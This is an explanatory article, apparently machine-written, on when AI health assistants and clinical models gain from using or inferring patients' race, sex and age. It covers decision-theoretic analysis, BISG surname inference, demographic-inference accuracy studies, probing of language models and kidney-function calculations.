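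Suppose 1,000 patients have the same age and weight, and a test is worthwhile when the risk of disease exceeds 1.5%. Of these patients, 400 belong to a group with a 2% risk and 600 to a group with a 1% risk. The average risk is 1.4%, so a doctor who ignores the group tests nobody. A doctor who uses it tests the 400, each of whom gains on average 0.5% of the benefit of finding a case. Their total gain equals the benefit of finding two cases with no burden from testing. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) showed that the gain per patient is always the share of patients whose treatment changes (here 40%) multiplied by the average gain to those patients (here 0.5%). In this example, that is equivalent to finding 20 cases per 10,000 patients.

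The general proof uses Jensen's inequality. The best a doctor can do for a patient with risk r is the larger of 0 and r − t, and the graph of that function bends upwards. For any such function, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average:

average of max(0, r − t) ≥ max(0, average r − t)

The left side is what the doctor achieves by using the group, and the right side is what the doctor achieves by ignoring it.

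The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The doctor knows the true risk in each group.
- The outcome the doctor predicts is the one that matters for the patient's health.
- The doctor aims only to do the best for each patient.
- Treating one patient does not affect the others. This is reasonable for diabetes, but not for infections or waiting lists.

### A diabetes score with and without race

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) compares two models of diabetes risk to see what patients lose when a model leaves out race and ethnicity. Both models use age and BMI from a US health survey of about 18,000 adults, and one also uses race and ethnicity. The threshold for a diabetes test is a predicted risk of 1.5%.

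The race-free model gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, so the patient gets no test. But close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. On the scale above, the patient loses about 0.5% by missing the test. The model overestimates the risk for a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5. It gives 1.9% when the actual rate is 1.3%, so the patient has a test that is not worth having. Overall, the race-free model failed to recommend a worthwhile test for nearly 14% of Asian patients and recommended a needless one for about 9% of White patients.

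*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a larger race-free model that also used sex, waist size, family history, income, health insurance and access to food. The model was still miscalibrated by race.

Testing every group at the same rate, which some people would consider fair, would give some White patients tests that do them more harm than good and leave some Asian patients without tests they need. With the race-aware model, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients are above the 1.5% threshold. To equalise the rates, a health system would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients.

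### Why the gain is usually small

Coots and colleagues (2025) measured how much patients gain from the better predictions. They studied three US risk models that use race: the pooled cohort equations for heart disease and two National Cancer Institute tools for breast and lung cancer. For each model, they made a race-free version by averaging its estimates for the four racial groups, weighted by how common each group is among people with the same other risk factors.

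| Decision | Threshold | People who get the same decision either way | Gain from adding race, per 10,000 people | Gain from the race-free model over treating nobody, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 2.0 | 388 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 0.49 | 11 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 1.76 | 158 |

For heart disease, adding race does as much good as sparing about 27 people in every 10,000 a needless course of statins.

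The gain from adding race is small because it changes almost everyone's estimated risk but changes the decision only for people near the treatment threshold, for whom treatment and no treatment are about equally good. Suppose the threshold for a statin is 7.5%, and adding race raises a patient's estimate from 7% to 8%, so the patient starts one. The gain to that patient is 8% − 7.5%, or 50 per 10,000. If 2% of patients change in this way, the average gain across all patients is 1 per 10,000.

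Some groups gain more from the use of race than the population average. A race-free model mostly reflects the majority, so minority patients gain most from adding race, though no group in the three examples gained more than 17 per 10,000. In the diabetes study, adding race would change the screening decision for 16% of Asian, 7% of White, 4% of Hispanic and 3% of Black Americans. If a test costs $100 including the patient's time, Coots and colleagues calculate that using race is worth about $7.70 per Asian patient and $1.60 per White patient. It is worth about five cents per Black or Hispanic patient, even though the race-free model underestimates their risk too.

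A British study found a similar pattern. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) used data on about 478,000 people to build models for deciding who joins a diabetes prevention programme. Leaving out ethnicity reduced net benefit for Asian patients by 32 per 10,000, on a slightly different scale. Asian patients made up only 2.1% of the data, so this loss barely affects the overall average.

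Coots and colleagues assumed that the race-aware models were correct, and they derived the race-free versions from them instead of training new ones, which might perform better. Both choices could exaggerate the estimated gain from using race. But they also assumed that early treatment helps every group equally. If it doesn't, a race-aware model could be worth more than they estimated.

Decisions can also change for many patients with little effect on average utility. UTICalc is a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to take a urine sample by catheter from a feverish young child. Its developers replaced race with the child's history of infections and the length of the fever. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, found that the replacement changed the advice for 34 of 112 Black children, mostly towards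 a catheter, and for 43 of 180 other children, mostly away from one. Average expected utility was 0.9504 before and 0.9499 after, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers calculated utility from what patients or insurers pay, which may not capture a child's pain.

### When there is not enough treatment for everyone

Knowing a patient's race matters much more when a health system cannot treat everyone who would benefit. The cut-off then depends on capacity and can be far above the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Suppose only people with a heart disease risk above 12%, about a quarter of the sample, can get statins. A patient whose estimate rises from 11% to 13% gains 13% − 7.5% = 5.5%, which is 11 times the gain of the patient who went from 7% to 8%. In this scenario, Coots and colleagues estimate that adding race gains Black patients about 80 per 10,000.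 For diabetes, if only the riskiest half of Americans could be tested, the gain for racial minorities would rise about tenfold.

Rationing also raises a different ethical question, because moving one patient up the queue moves another down. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, separate predictions that help a patient choose, such as whether to take a statin, from predictions where everyone wants the same result, such as a high place on a transplant list. They think much of the reluctance to use race in medicine comes from cases like bail and lending, where a prediction moves a person up or down a scale and everyone agrees which end is better.

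A health system that rations care may also have to choose between the greatest total benefit and more benefit for the worst off. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied lung scans when only 3% of people can have one. Favouring the most deprived fifth of the population could raise that group's benefit by 4.2 per 10,000 while lowering the overall benefit by at most 0.8. Whether that is a good trade is a value judgement. An assistant that ranks a hospital's patients for a limited programme faces this choice, but one that advises a single person about a blood test seldom does.

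### What a question adds to a guess

Manski's proof applies to any fact that helps to predict disease, so taken literally it implies that an assistant should use a surname such as "Tran". Manski and colleagues argue that race is useful even when doctors measure it imperfectly, until better measures are available. But an assistant can often get a better measure by asking the patient.

The same scale gives the value of asking. Let p be the probability that the patient belongs to group A. People in group A have a risk of rA, which is above the threshold t, and everyone else has a risk of rB, which is below it. The assistant can do one of three things:

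- Recommend the test without asking. Group A patients gain and the others lose, so the average gain is p(rA − t) − (1 − p)(t − rB).
- Advise against the test without asking. The gain is 0.
- Ask, and recommend the test only to patients in group A. The average gain is p(rA − t).

The value of asking is the difference between the last option and the better of the other two:

value of asking = the smaller of p(rA − t) and (1 − p)(t − rB)

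The first term is the expected loss from failing to test people in group A, and the second is the expected loss from testing people outside it. If the assistant doesn't ask which group the patient belongs to, its best option is the one with the smaller expected loss. Asking removes that loss.

Suppose an assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that a patient like Linda Tran has Asian ancestry. Suppose also that her diabetes risk is 2% if she does and 1% if she doesn't, and that the threshold for testing is 1.5%. Then p(rA − t) is 0.8 × 0.5%, or 40 per 10,000, and (1 − p)(t − rB) is 0.2 × 0.5%, or 10 per 10,000. Recommending the test based on her name gains 40 − 10 = 30 per 10,000. Asking about her ancestry first gains 40 per 10,000, so asking adds 10 per 10,000.

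With the same risks and threshold, the value of asking depends on how sure the assistant is:

| Chance that the patient is in group A | Average risk | Best advice without asking | Value of asking, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | No test | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.2% | No test | 10 |
| 50% | 1.5% | Either | 25 |
| 80% | 1.8% | Test | 10 |
| 99% | 1.99% | Test | 0.5 |

Asking about a patient's group is most useful when the average risk is at the decision threshold. It is useless when both groups are on the same side of the threshold, because the answer cannot change the advice. An assistant therefore has no medical reason to start every conversation by asking about ancestry.

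Converting this value into money lets us compare it with the cost of asking a question. If a $100 diabetes test is just worth having at a 1.5% risk, then finding a case is worth about $6,700, and 10 cases per 10,000 patients is worth about $6.70 per patient. Ten seconds of a patient's time costs about eight cents at $30 an hour, so asking is worth it unless the patient would pay more than about $6.60 to avoid the question. Some patients might, and surveys of what patients want are the right evidence on that.

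If the patient declines to answer, the assistant still has its guess and has lost only a little time, but it is worse if the patient leaves. Even if none of the patients who leave ever have the test, asking is still better than relying on the guess in this example as long as fewer than a quarter of patients leave, since three-quarters of 40 is 30. This ignores whatever else those patients would have learned from the conversation.

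In this example, acting on the name gains 30 per 10,000 over ignoring it, and asking adds only 10 more. This is the strongest argument for using guesses, but it depends on the 80% figure being right. If only 30% of patients with similar names and writing have Asian ancestry, recommending the test to all of them gains 15 and loses 35 per 10,000, a net loss of 20 compared with ignoring the name. Asking still gains 15. However bad the guess, asking cannot do worse than ignoring ancestry, apart from the burden of the question.

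The risk figures can also be wrong for a guessed group. In surveys, people usually describe their own race, so the diabetes rate among people who call themselves Asian may differ from the rate among people whom an assistant classifies as Asian by name. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2025) studied this kind of mismatch in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* and found that the range of possible true risks can be wide. They also found that the information needed to narrow it is available only in special cases. An assistant can reduce the problem by asking patients the same question the survey used.

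### How a group can lose by giving its data

In practice, a model that uses demographic attributes can make worse predictions for some of the groups it is supposed to help. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a test that they call fair use. It compares a personalised model, which uses group attributes, with a generic model trained without them. The personalised model passes if it meets two conditions:

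- Every group gets predictions at least as accurate as those from the generic model.
- No group would get more accurate predictions by claiming to belong to another group.

For example, one model screened 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Adding age and sex as inputs cut the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

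A made-up example shows how this can happen. In a group of 101 people, all 25 young men and all 25 older women have a disease, and none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A generic model that calls everyone healthy makes 50 mistakes. A simple personalised model adds one term for age and one for sex, so it cannot represent a disease that depends on the combination of the two. The best it can do is call everyone ill except the older men. That cuts the mistakes to 24, but they are all among young women, for whom the generic model made none.

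This is consistent with Manski's proof, which assumes that the doctor knows each group's true risk. Developers have to estimate that risk, often from few patients and with a simple equation. They also tend to choose the equation with the best overall accuracy, which favours large groups.

The problem was common in real medical data. Suriyakumar and colleagues built models for six clinical prediction tasks using the standard approach, logistic regression with a separate term for each attribute. In four of the six tasks, the model failed the fair-use test on error rate for at least one group. The researchers then predicted the risk of death for 2,066 intensive care patients with kidney injury, with and without using sex and race. Adding these attributes raised the error rate by 2.7 percentage points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men recorded as neither Black nor white. The simplest remedy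 is to give those groups the predictions made without sex and race. Developers still need data on race to find such failures, but they can tell patients that they will use the data only for checking.

The fair-use test is also about consent, because members of a group that gets worse predictions by reporting an attribute would do better to withhold it or lie. Passing the test does not prove that patients have consented, and some may reasonably decide that a small gain is not worth the disclosure. A patient whose assistant infers the attribute cannot withhold it, so the developer has to check that each group benefits, for example by comparing the assistant's accuracy for each group with and without the attribute.

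### Using the attribute to choose a test

Sometimes the best use of a patient's ancestry is to decide whether to run a test whose result makes ancestry irrelevant. Carbamazepine, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, can cause a rare and sometimes fatal reaction in which the skin blisters and peels off. The risk is much higher in people with a genetic variant called HLA-B*1502. Under the drug's US label, doctors should test for the variant before prescribing carbamazepine to patients whose ancestry makes them more likely to carry it.

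A weak guess can be enough to justify such a test, because the test is cheap and the reaction can kill. Suppose missing a carrier is about 200 times as bad as running a needless test, so testing is justified when the chance of carrying the variant is above 0.5%. If 15% of people in some population carry the variant, even a 4% chance that the patient has ancestry there gives a 0.6% chance of carrying it, which is enough to justify the test. If the assistant guesses wrong, the patient has one unnecessary genetic test. An assistant could avoid guessing by telling everyone who asks about starting carbamazepine that the test exists and who needs it.

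It is usually better to ask about something more specific than race. According to the label, more than 15% of people in Hong Kong, Thailand and Malaysia carry HLA-B*1502, compared with under 1% in Japan and Korea, so a doctor who knows only that a patient is "Asian" knows little about the risk. Country of origin may also be more informative than race for liver cancer. Shazia Siddique, a physician and researcher, is studying whether using it instead of race in a screening guideline would reduce disparities, according to Medical Xpress (2024). She also wants developers to state what race stands for in each algorithm, because doctors may not know.

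Diabetes screening is similar. The diagnosis depends on the blood test, and Tran's ancestry affects only when to offer it. Manski suggests that data on patients' DNA and surroundings might one day make it unnecessary to use race in other medical decisions too.

### The case against using race, and the replies

One objection is that race has no place in a medical calculation because it is a social category. Msimang (2024) explains in *Prescribing Race* that there is now a scientific consensus that race is not a valid biological or genetic category. Manski replies that a prediction does not depend on what race is. Doctors, for example, use a family history of breast cancer without knowing how much of the risk comes from shared genes rather than shared surroundings.

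The health economist Anirban Basu regards race as a social category but supports using it in some clinical algorithms. In an article for Inverse, he distinguishes diagnostic algorithms, which estimate whether a patient already has a condition such as gallstones, from prognostic ones, which predict future outcomes. According to Healthcare Economist's *Should race/ethnicity variables should be used in developing clinical prediction algorithms?* (2023), he favours including race in diagnostic models and some prognostic ones, but opposes it in models that direct resources to the patients expected to benefit most.

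Another dispute is whether doctors need a plausible causal mechanism before they use a race correction. Vyas and colleagues say they do, whereas Manski argues that a statistical association is enough. Manski is right about predictions for the population that supplied the data. But an association that nobody can explain may not hold in another country or a later decade, as the English and Brazilian studies of the kidney equation suggest.

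Critics also argue that using race in medicine teaches people to see it as biological. David Jones, who co-wrote *Hidden in Plain Sight*, says in The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine* that the practice "provides a precedent for people to think that race is real". The AMA's *Call race-based algorithms what they are* summarises an article by Madeleine Kane and colleagues, who object that race corrections treat people of colour as abnormal variants of a white patient and undermine shared decisions between doctors and patients. Manski considers the fear of misuse understandable but thinks it would be a serious mistake to give up accuracy because of it.

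The gains are small, which strengthens the critics' argument. For heart disease, adding race to the model gains 2.0 per 10,000 on top of the 388 that the race-free model already provides. If using race led about one patient in 200 to distrust the advice and ignore it, the average gain would disappear. Coots and colleagues accept this point and suggest that the benefits may not justify using race if doing so reduces trust in medicine. The argument is weaker for a group with a larger gain, such as Asian Americans in diabetes screening, and weaker still when treatment is scarce.

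A further objection is that race often stands in for the effects of racism. In *Healing the past, reimagining the present, investing in the future*, Briggs (2022) replied to Manski that race is "not just another covariate" because it is a proxy for many other factors that are more likely to be social than biological. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that a race term can make a health gap look like the result of a fixed trait, so people do less about the causes.

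Manski and colleagues respond with a two-stage model. In the first stage, society can spend money on preventing disease, including by reducing poverty and discrimination. In the second, a doctor treats patients whose risk already reflects what happened before. Even if racism caused a patient's extra risk, the doctor does best by recognising that risk. For example, if an insurer refuses to pay for modern insulin, a doctor should prescribe an older type that the patient can afford, and can campaign separately for better coverage. The model treats prevention and treatment as separate decisions, so it cannot show whether race terms in medicine weaken the political will to prevent disease.

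Using race can also make predictions worse if the data measure the wrong outcome. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes a well-known algorithm that used patients' past health care use to estimate how much care they needed. Because Black patients faced more barriers to care, they used less of it, and the algorithm enrolled fewer of them in a care programme even when they were sicker. Adding race to such a model could make the error worse, because the model would predict lower need for Black patients. Manski's proof assumes this problem doesn't arise, and Coots and colleagues list it as a limit of their analysis. How researchers measured the outcome therefore matters. Blood test results from a survey are safer than recorded diagnoses, which miss people who rarely see a doctor.

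Unreliable data can also be a reason to include race in a prediction. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 Black and White adults in the southeastern United States and predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Black participants had more cancer than White participants but were less likely to report a family history of the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no difference among Black participants, probably in part because many of their relatives' cancers went unreported.

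A model without race treated "no family history" as equally reassuring for everyone, so it underestimated Black participants' risk. When Zink and colleagues added race, the share of Black people in the riskier half of participants rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Leaving race out would have meant less screening for Black patients. But adding it barely improved the model's ability to rank patients by risk, and the researchers caution that race adjustments may not help in other settings.

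An assistant can also deal with missing family history by asking how much the patient knows about their relatives' health and treating "I'm not sure" differently from "no".

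## How accurately AI systems infer demographics, and what errors do

In the example of Linda Tran, acting on her name was worthwhile if 80% of similar patients had Asian ancestry and harmful if only 30% did. Whether an assistant can rely on a guess therefore depends on how often such guesses are right. Researchers have measured this for guesses based on scans, names, voices and conversations. Some systems are nearly always right, others are no more accurate than if they guessed the largest group every time, and many are much more accurate for some groups than for others.

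### Race from medical images

Studies of scans usually report the area under the curve (AUC). For race, this is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen Black patient's scan a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen scan from a patient who is not Black. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, models had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They did about as well on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

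Judy Gichoya's team found no simple explanation for how models recognise race in medical scans. BMI alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body size reached at most 0.65. Models still recognised race after the researchers removed information about bone density. One-ninth of the image was usually enough, so developers cannot remove racial information just by cropping the scan.

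A model can also learn race when nobody trains it to. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a model only to find disease on chest X-rays. They then froze it and trained one new final layer to predict race from the features it had already learned, with an AUC of 0.86. This shows that information about race is present in an ordinary diagnostic model, but not that the model uses it to diagnose.

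The result may not hold for every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models accurately predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted race less well, and their performance dropped at other institutions. They seemed to detect characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups in the training data.

When a group is small, many of the patients a model assigns to it may not belong to it, even if the model has a high AUC. Only 6% of patients in one of the chest X-ray collections were Black. Suppose a model recognises 90% of Black patients and wrongly labels 10% of everyone else as Black. Among 1,000 patients, 60 of them Black, it would correctly label 54 Black patients but also label 94 others as Black, so nearly two-thirds of the patients it labels Black would be mislabelled.

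### Race from a surname and an address

Researchers who study inequality in the United States often have no record of people's race, so they estimate it from surname and address. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, set out the calculation:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | area) × P(race | surname) ÷ P(race)

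The first term is the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. The other two show how much more common a race is among people with that surname than in the whole country. The sign ∝ means the results for all races still have to be scaled to add up to 100%.

Suppose 40% of people with some surname are Asian, 40% are White and 20% are Black. The table shows the estimate for two neighbourhoods, calculated using approximate national shares from the 2020 census.

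| | Asian | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the US population | 6% | 58% | 12% |
| Share of people with the surname | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Second row ÷ first row | 6.67 | 0.69 | 1.67 |
| Neighbourhood 1 | 2% | 80% | 18% |
| **Estimate in neighbourhood 1** | 14% | 56% | 30% |
| Neighbourhood 2 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| **Estimate in neighbourhood 2** | 84% | 11% | 5% |

The same surname can suggest that someone is Asian in one place and White in another. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) had a language model list Asian surnames. The list included Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. An assistant that sees only a name can easily misjudge a patient's race this way, because it ignores how rare a group is where the patient lives.

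BISG assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. This is often false for Asian Americans, because Vietnamese and Korean families have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

BISG ranks people well for large racial groups. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* cites AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. But individual errors are still common. According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG gave the wrong race for 15.1% of Florida voters and missed 99% of those in the "Other" category. It often classified members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White.

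Rare surnames cause further errors. The census list covers only surnames with at least 100 bearers, which leaves out about 10% of the population. In Florida and North Carolina, Dasanaike and Imai found that the list lacked the surnames of 16–18% of Asian voters and 10–12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6–11% of White voters. The standard method then uses the address alone, which for Asian and Hispanic voters was barely more accurate than a baseline that ignores both name and address. A model trained on full names did much better.

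Turning a probability into a label adds another error. In neighbourhood 1, a system that picks the most likely race would label everyone there with that surname White and be wrong 44% of the time. When Chasalow and colleagues labelled every Florida voter by their most likely race, they overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Adding up the probabilities instead cut the errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points. They also show that such labels make gaps between groups look smaller than they are. The medical debt study used single labels, so it may understate racial differences in debt.

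BISG is therefore better for checking whether a health system treats groups equally than for advising one patient. In the Stanford HAI interview, James Zou suggests using AI's guesses about race for such audits when records don't include it. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* states that BISG is not designed to assign race to individual records.

### Attributes from names, voices and conversations

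Chatbots usually don't have a person's address. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models guessed the demographics of 263 X users from their names alone. They correctly guessed gender for 94% of users, race for 69%, age group for 35%, and all three for 23%.

Average accuracy can hide a bias towards one answer. Ambilduke and colleagues found that the speech model Voxtral correctly classified about 93% of women's voices but only 11% of men's. Step-Audio2 showed the opposite bias on a set of health and product questions, recognising 98% of men and 56% of women. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Anthropic's Claude guessed people's race from their social media posts with 79% accuracy. But 79% of those people were White, so always answering "White" would have been just as accurate.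 Claude recognised 96% of the White people and did little better than chance for everyone else.

The best evidence on real chatbot users comes from *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026). The researchers collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. They removed messages in which users described their own demographics, then asked the open model Llama 3.3 to infer the three attributes from the rest.

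| Group | Share the model identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Men | 89% |
| Women | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 35% |
| Aged 45 or over | 0% |
| Living in India | 95% |
| Living in Brazil | 81% |
| Living in Nigeria | 75% |
| Living in Pakistan | 53% |

For gender, the model was right about 76% of the time, while always answering "man" would have been right 66% of the time. Its written explanations suggest that it failed because it treated technical questions as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and interest in current topics as a sign of youth. Age is the most useful of these attributes in medicine, and the model did not identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

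AI systems can infer less about a user from a single conversation than from a whole history. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) gave the model Kimi K2.6 about 7,500 real conversations, one at a time, and asked it for seven attributes of the user. The model did better than always guessing the largest group on only two attributes, gender and English proficiency. On ethnicity, it scored 68, while always guessing the largest group scored 73.

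### How researchers read a model's estimate of its user

These studies asked models for a guess. A model may also hold an estimate that it never puts into words, and researchers look for one with a linear probe. As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these lists. It learns one weight per number for each group, multiplies the activations by the weights and adds up the results:

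score for a group = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. The probe predicts the group with the highest score. If it is accurate on conversations it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the attribute.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* reports that probes trained on thousands of synthetic conversations read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2 with 94–98% accuracy. The researchers added an unfinished sentence about the user's attribute to each conversation and applied the probe at that point.

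*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) challenges the conclusion that these figures reveal a model of the user. It reports that simple classifiers working only from the words of the conversations, with no access to Llama 2, were about as accurate as the probes. The classifiers scored 98% for age, the same as the probes, and 92% for gender, against the probes' 94%. The synthetic users' wording contained so many clues that anything that encoded the words would also have encoded the attribute. High probe accuracy therefore can't prove that the model has an estimate of its user, though it may still have one.

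A stronger test is to change the internal estimate and see whether the answer changes. Chen, Wu and colleagues ran such a test in *What Kind of User Are You?*, presented at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cue's effect on an answer passes through an intermediate step. For example, researchers can change a cue to the user's gender but reset the internal signal for gender to its previous value. If the answer also goes back to what it was, the cue affected the answer through that signal.

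Chen and colleagues found signals for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several open models. Adjusting these signals changed the style and content of the answers, which suggests that the signals help determine how the chatbots respond. The study did not cover race, so it doesn't show whether a patient's apparent race affects answers in the same way.

### When a stereotype overrides what the user said

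Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained the probes in *Reading Between the Prompts* only on introductions, which avoided the problem of revealing wording. Some introductions stated an attribute, such as "I am a 16-year-old", and others gave no information. The probes could therefore learn how the model represents a stated attribute without learning stereotypes.

The researchers then wrote 14,000 conversations for three small open models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2). The conversations covered 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. After the introduction, the simulated user asked for six rounds of advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some items were neutral, such as bread, and others were stereotypical, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

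When users stated a demographic attribute and then discussed neutral items, the models mostly retained the attribute. Probes of Llama were still over 90% accurate at the end of the conversation, but the accuracy of OLMo's probes for age fell to 67%.

When users did not state their identity, the models often inferred one from stereotypical items. Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Asian-associated items, compared with 7.4% of those with neutral items. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. But when users asked questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. When asked to write about the user at a festival from their own culture, Llama described Korean street food and K-pop. Patients therefore cannot reliably find out what an assistant has assumed about them by asking it.

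Some stereotypes overrode what users had said about themselves. When users told Gemma that they were White or non-binary and then mentioned items associated with another group, its probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56–74% of conversations and the stated group in 24–39%. Llama was mainly affected by gender stereotypes, and its probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's indirect answers also mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

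Neplenbroek and colleagues tested a remedy called steering. They multiplied the probe's weights for the user's stated group by a fixed factor and added them to the model's activations while it wrote its answer. By the end of the conversation, the model's top inference matched the stated group in more than 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. If the factor was too large, the answer contained only the group's name.

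Steering was much less useful when the user had not stated the attribute. Pushing the model towards "no information" generally made its indirect answers mention the stereotyped group more often. Steering therefore depends on the patient stating the attribute, which is another reason to ask.

The conversations were scripted and none was medical, so the figures may not apply to health products. But someone with diabetes is likely to discuss food with an assistant at length, and food was one of the topics that misled these models.

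### Why average accuracy does not protect a patient

If a method infers demographics correctly for 90% of a population, patients in the other 10% get no benefit from that accuracy and usually don't know the method is wrong about them. For some patients, no answer the method could give would be correct.

Most systems choose one racial label for each person, but about 10% of Americans reported two or more races in the 2020 census. The choice of label can affect care. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Moving from Race-Based to Race-Conscious Medicine to Address Health Inequities* (2023), the kidney specialist Amaka Eneanya described a patient with one Black parent who identified as a Black woman. The patient asked her doctor to list her as White because the race factor in the old eGFR equation made her result too high to qualify for the kidney transplant waiting list.

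A system that inferred she was Black would have matched how she described herself and still kept her off the list. She got a better result by claiming to belong to another group, and the second condition of the fair-use test is meant to rule out such a gain.

Recorded attributes can be wrong too. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* compared Florida hospital records with mothers' self-reported race and ethnicity. The records were right for about 92% of Black mothers, 91% of White mothers and 81% of Hispanic mothers, but for only 57% of Asian and Pacific Islander mothers and 28% of Native American mothers. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* reports older data from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, in which staff had recorded 58% of Native American veterans and 47% of Asian and Pacific Islander veterans as White. For these groups,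 an assistant that relies on recorded attributes could be wrong about as often as one that infers them.

Errors in records can also hide a health risk from researchers. According to *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research*, poor ethnicity data in Scotland masked a 68% higher Covid-19 risk among White Gypsy/Travellers.

Even a correct inference about the user describes the wrong person when the question is about someone else. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. About one in seven conversations about symptoms or medical conditions was on behalf of someone else, such as a child, an ageing parent or a partner. The share is approximate because a language model classified the conversations from short summaries, and some gave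 no sign of whom they were about.

Relatives often share ancestry, but a user's age and sex are poor evidence of a parent's or child's. Suppose an assistant guesses the user's age group correctly 95% of the time, and one in seven questions is about someone in a different age group. If it always assumes that the user is the patient, it will get the patient's age group right for only about 81% of questions. It should ask "Is this for you?" before it asks about age or sex.

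### How much a wrong sex changes a kidney result

The race-free kidney equation from 2021 still uses sex. For a 60-year-old with a creatinine of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, it gives:

- Man: 142 × (1.2 ÷ 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^60 = 69
- Woman: 142 × (1.2 ÷ 0.7)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^60 × 1.012 = 52

These results fall on either side of 60, the limit for chronic kidney disease, so the same blood test can suggest disease in a woman and not in a man. The man's result is about a third higher, roughly twice the effect of the old race factor. The difference also matters at other limits:

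| Creatinine at age 60 | Result for a man | Result for a woman | Limit between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 69 | 52 | 60, diagnosis of chronic kidney disease |
| 2.1 | 35 | 26 | 30, US label rules out metformin |
| 3.0 | 23 | 17 | 20, transplant waiting time can start |

Laboratories usually print an eGFR beside the creatinine, so a wrong guess matters most when a patient gives an assistant only the creatinine. The model in Zaman and Garimella's study tended to misidentify women who mostly used their chatbots for programming as men. If such a woman's assistant made the same mistake, it would calculate her eGFR as 69 instead of 52 and tell her that it was above the limit. Mistaking a 65-year-old for a 35-year-old would also raise the eGFR, by about a fifth.

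Even a correct guess about a transgender patient's gender may not settle whether to use the male or female version of the kidney function equation. The versions differ because men on average have more muscle. Testosterone treatment adds muscle, so the female version may underestimate kidney function in a transgender man who takes it, while the male version may overestimate it if he still has less muscle than most men. An assistant can give both results, explain the difference and suggest a cystatin C test, but not if it has silently chosen one sex.

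### The harms of a wrong guess

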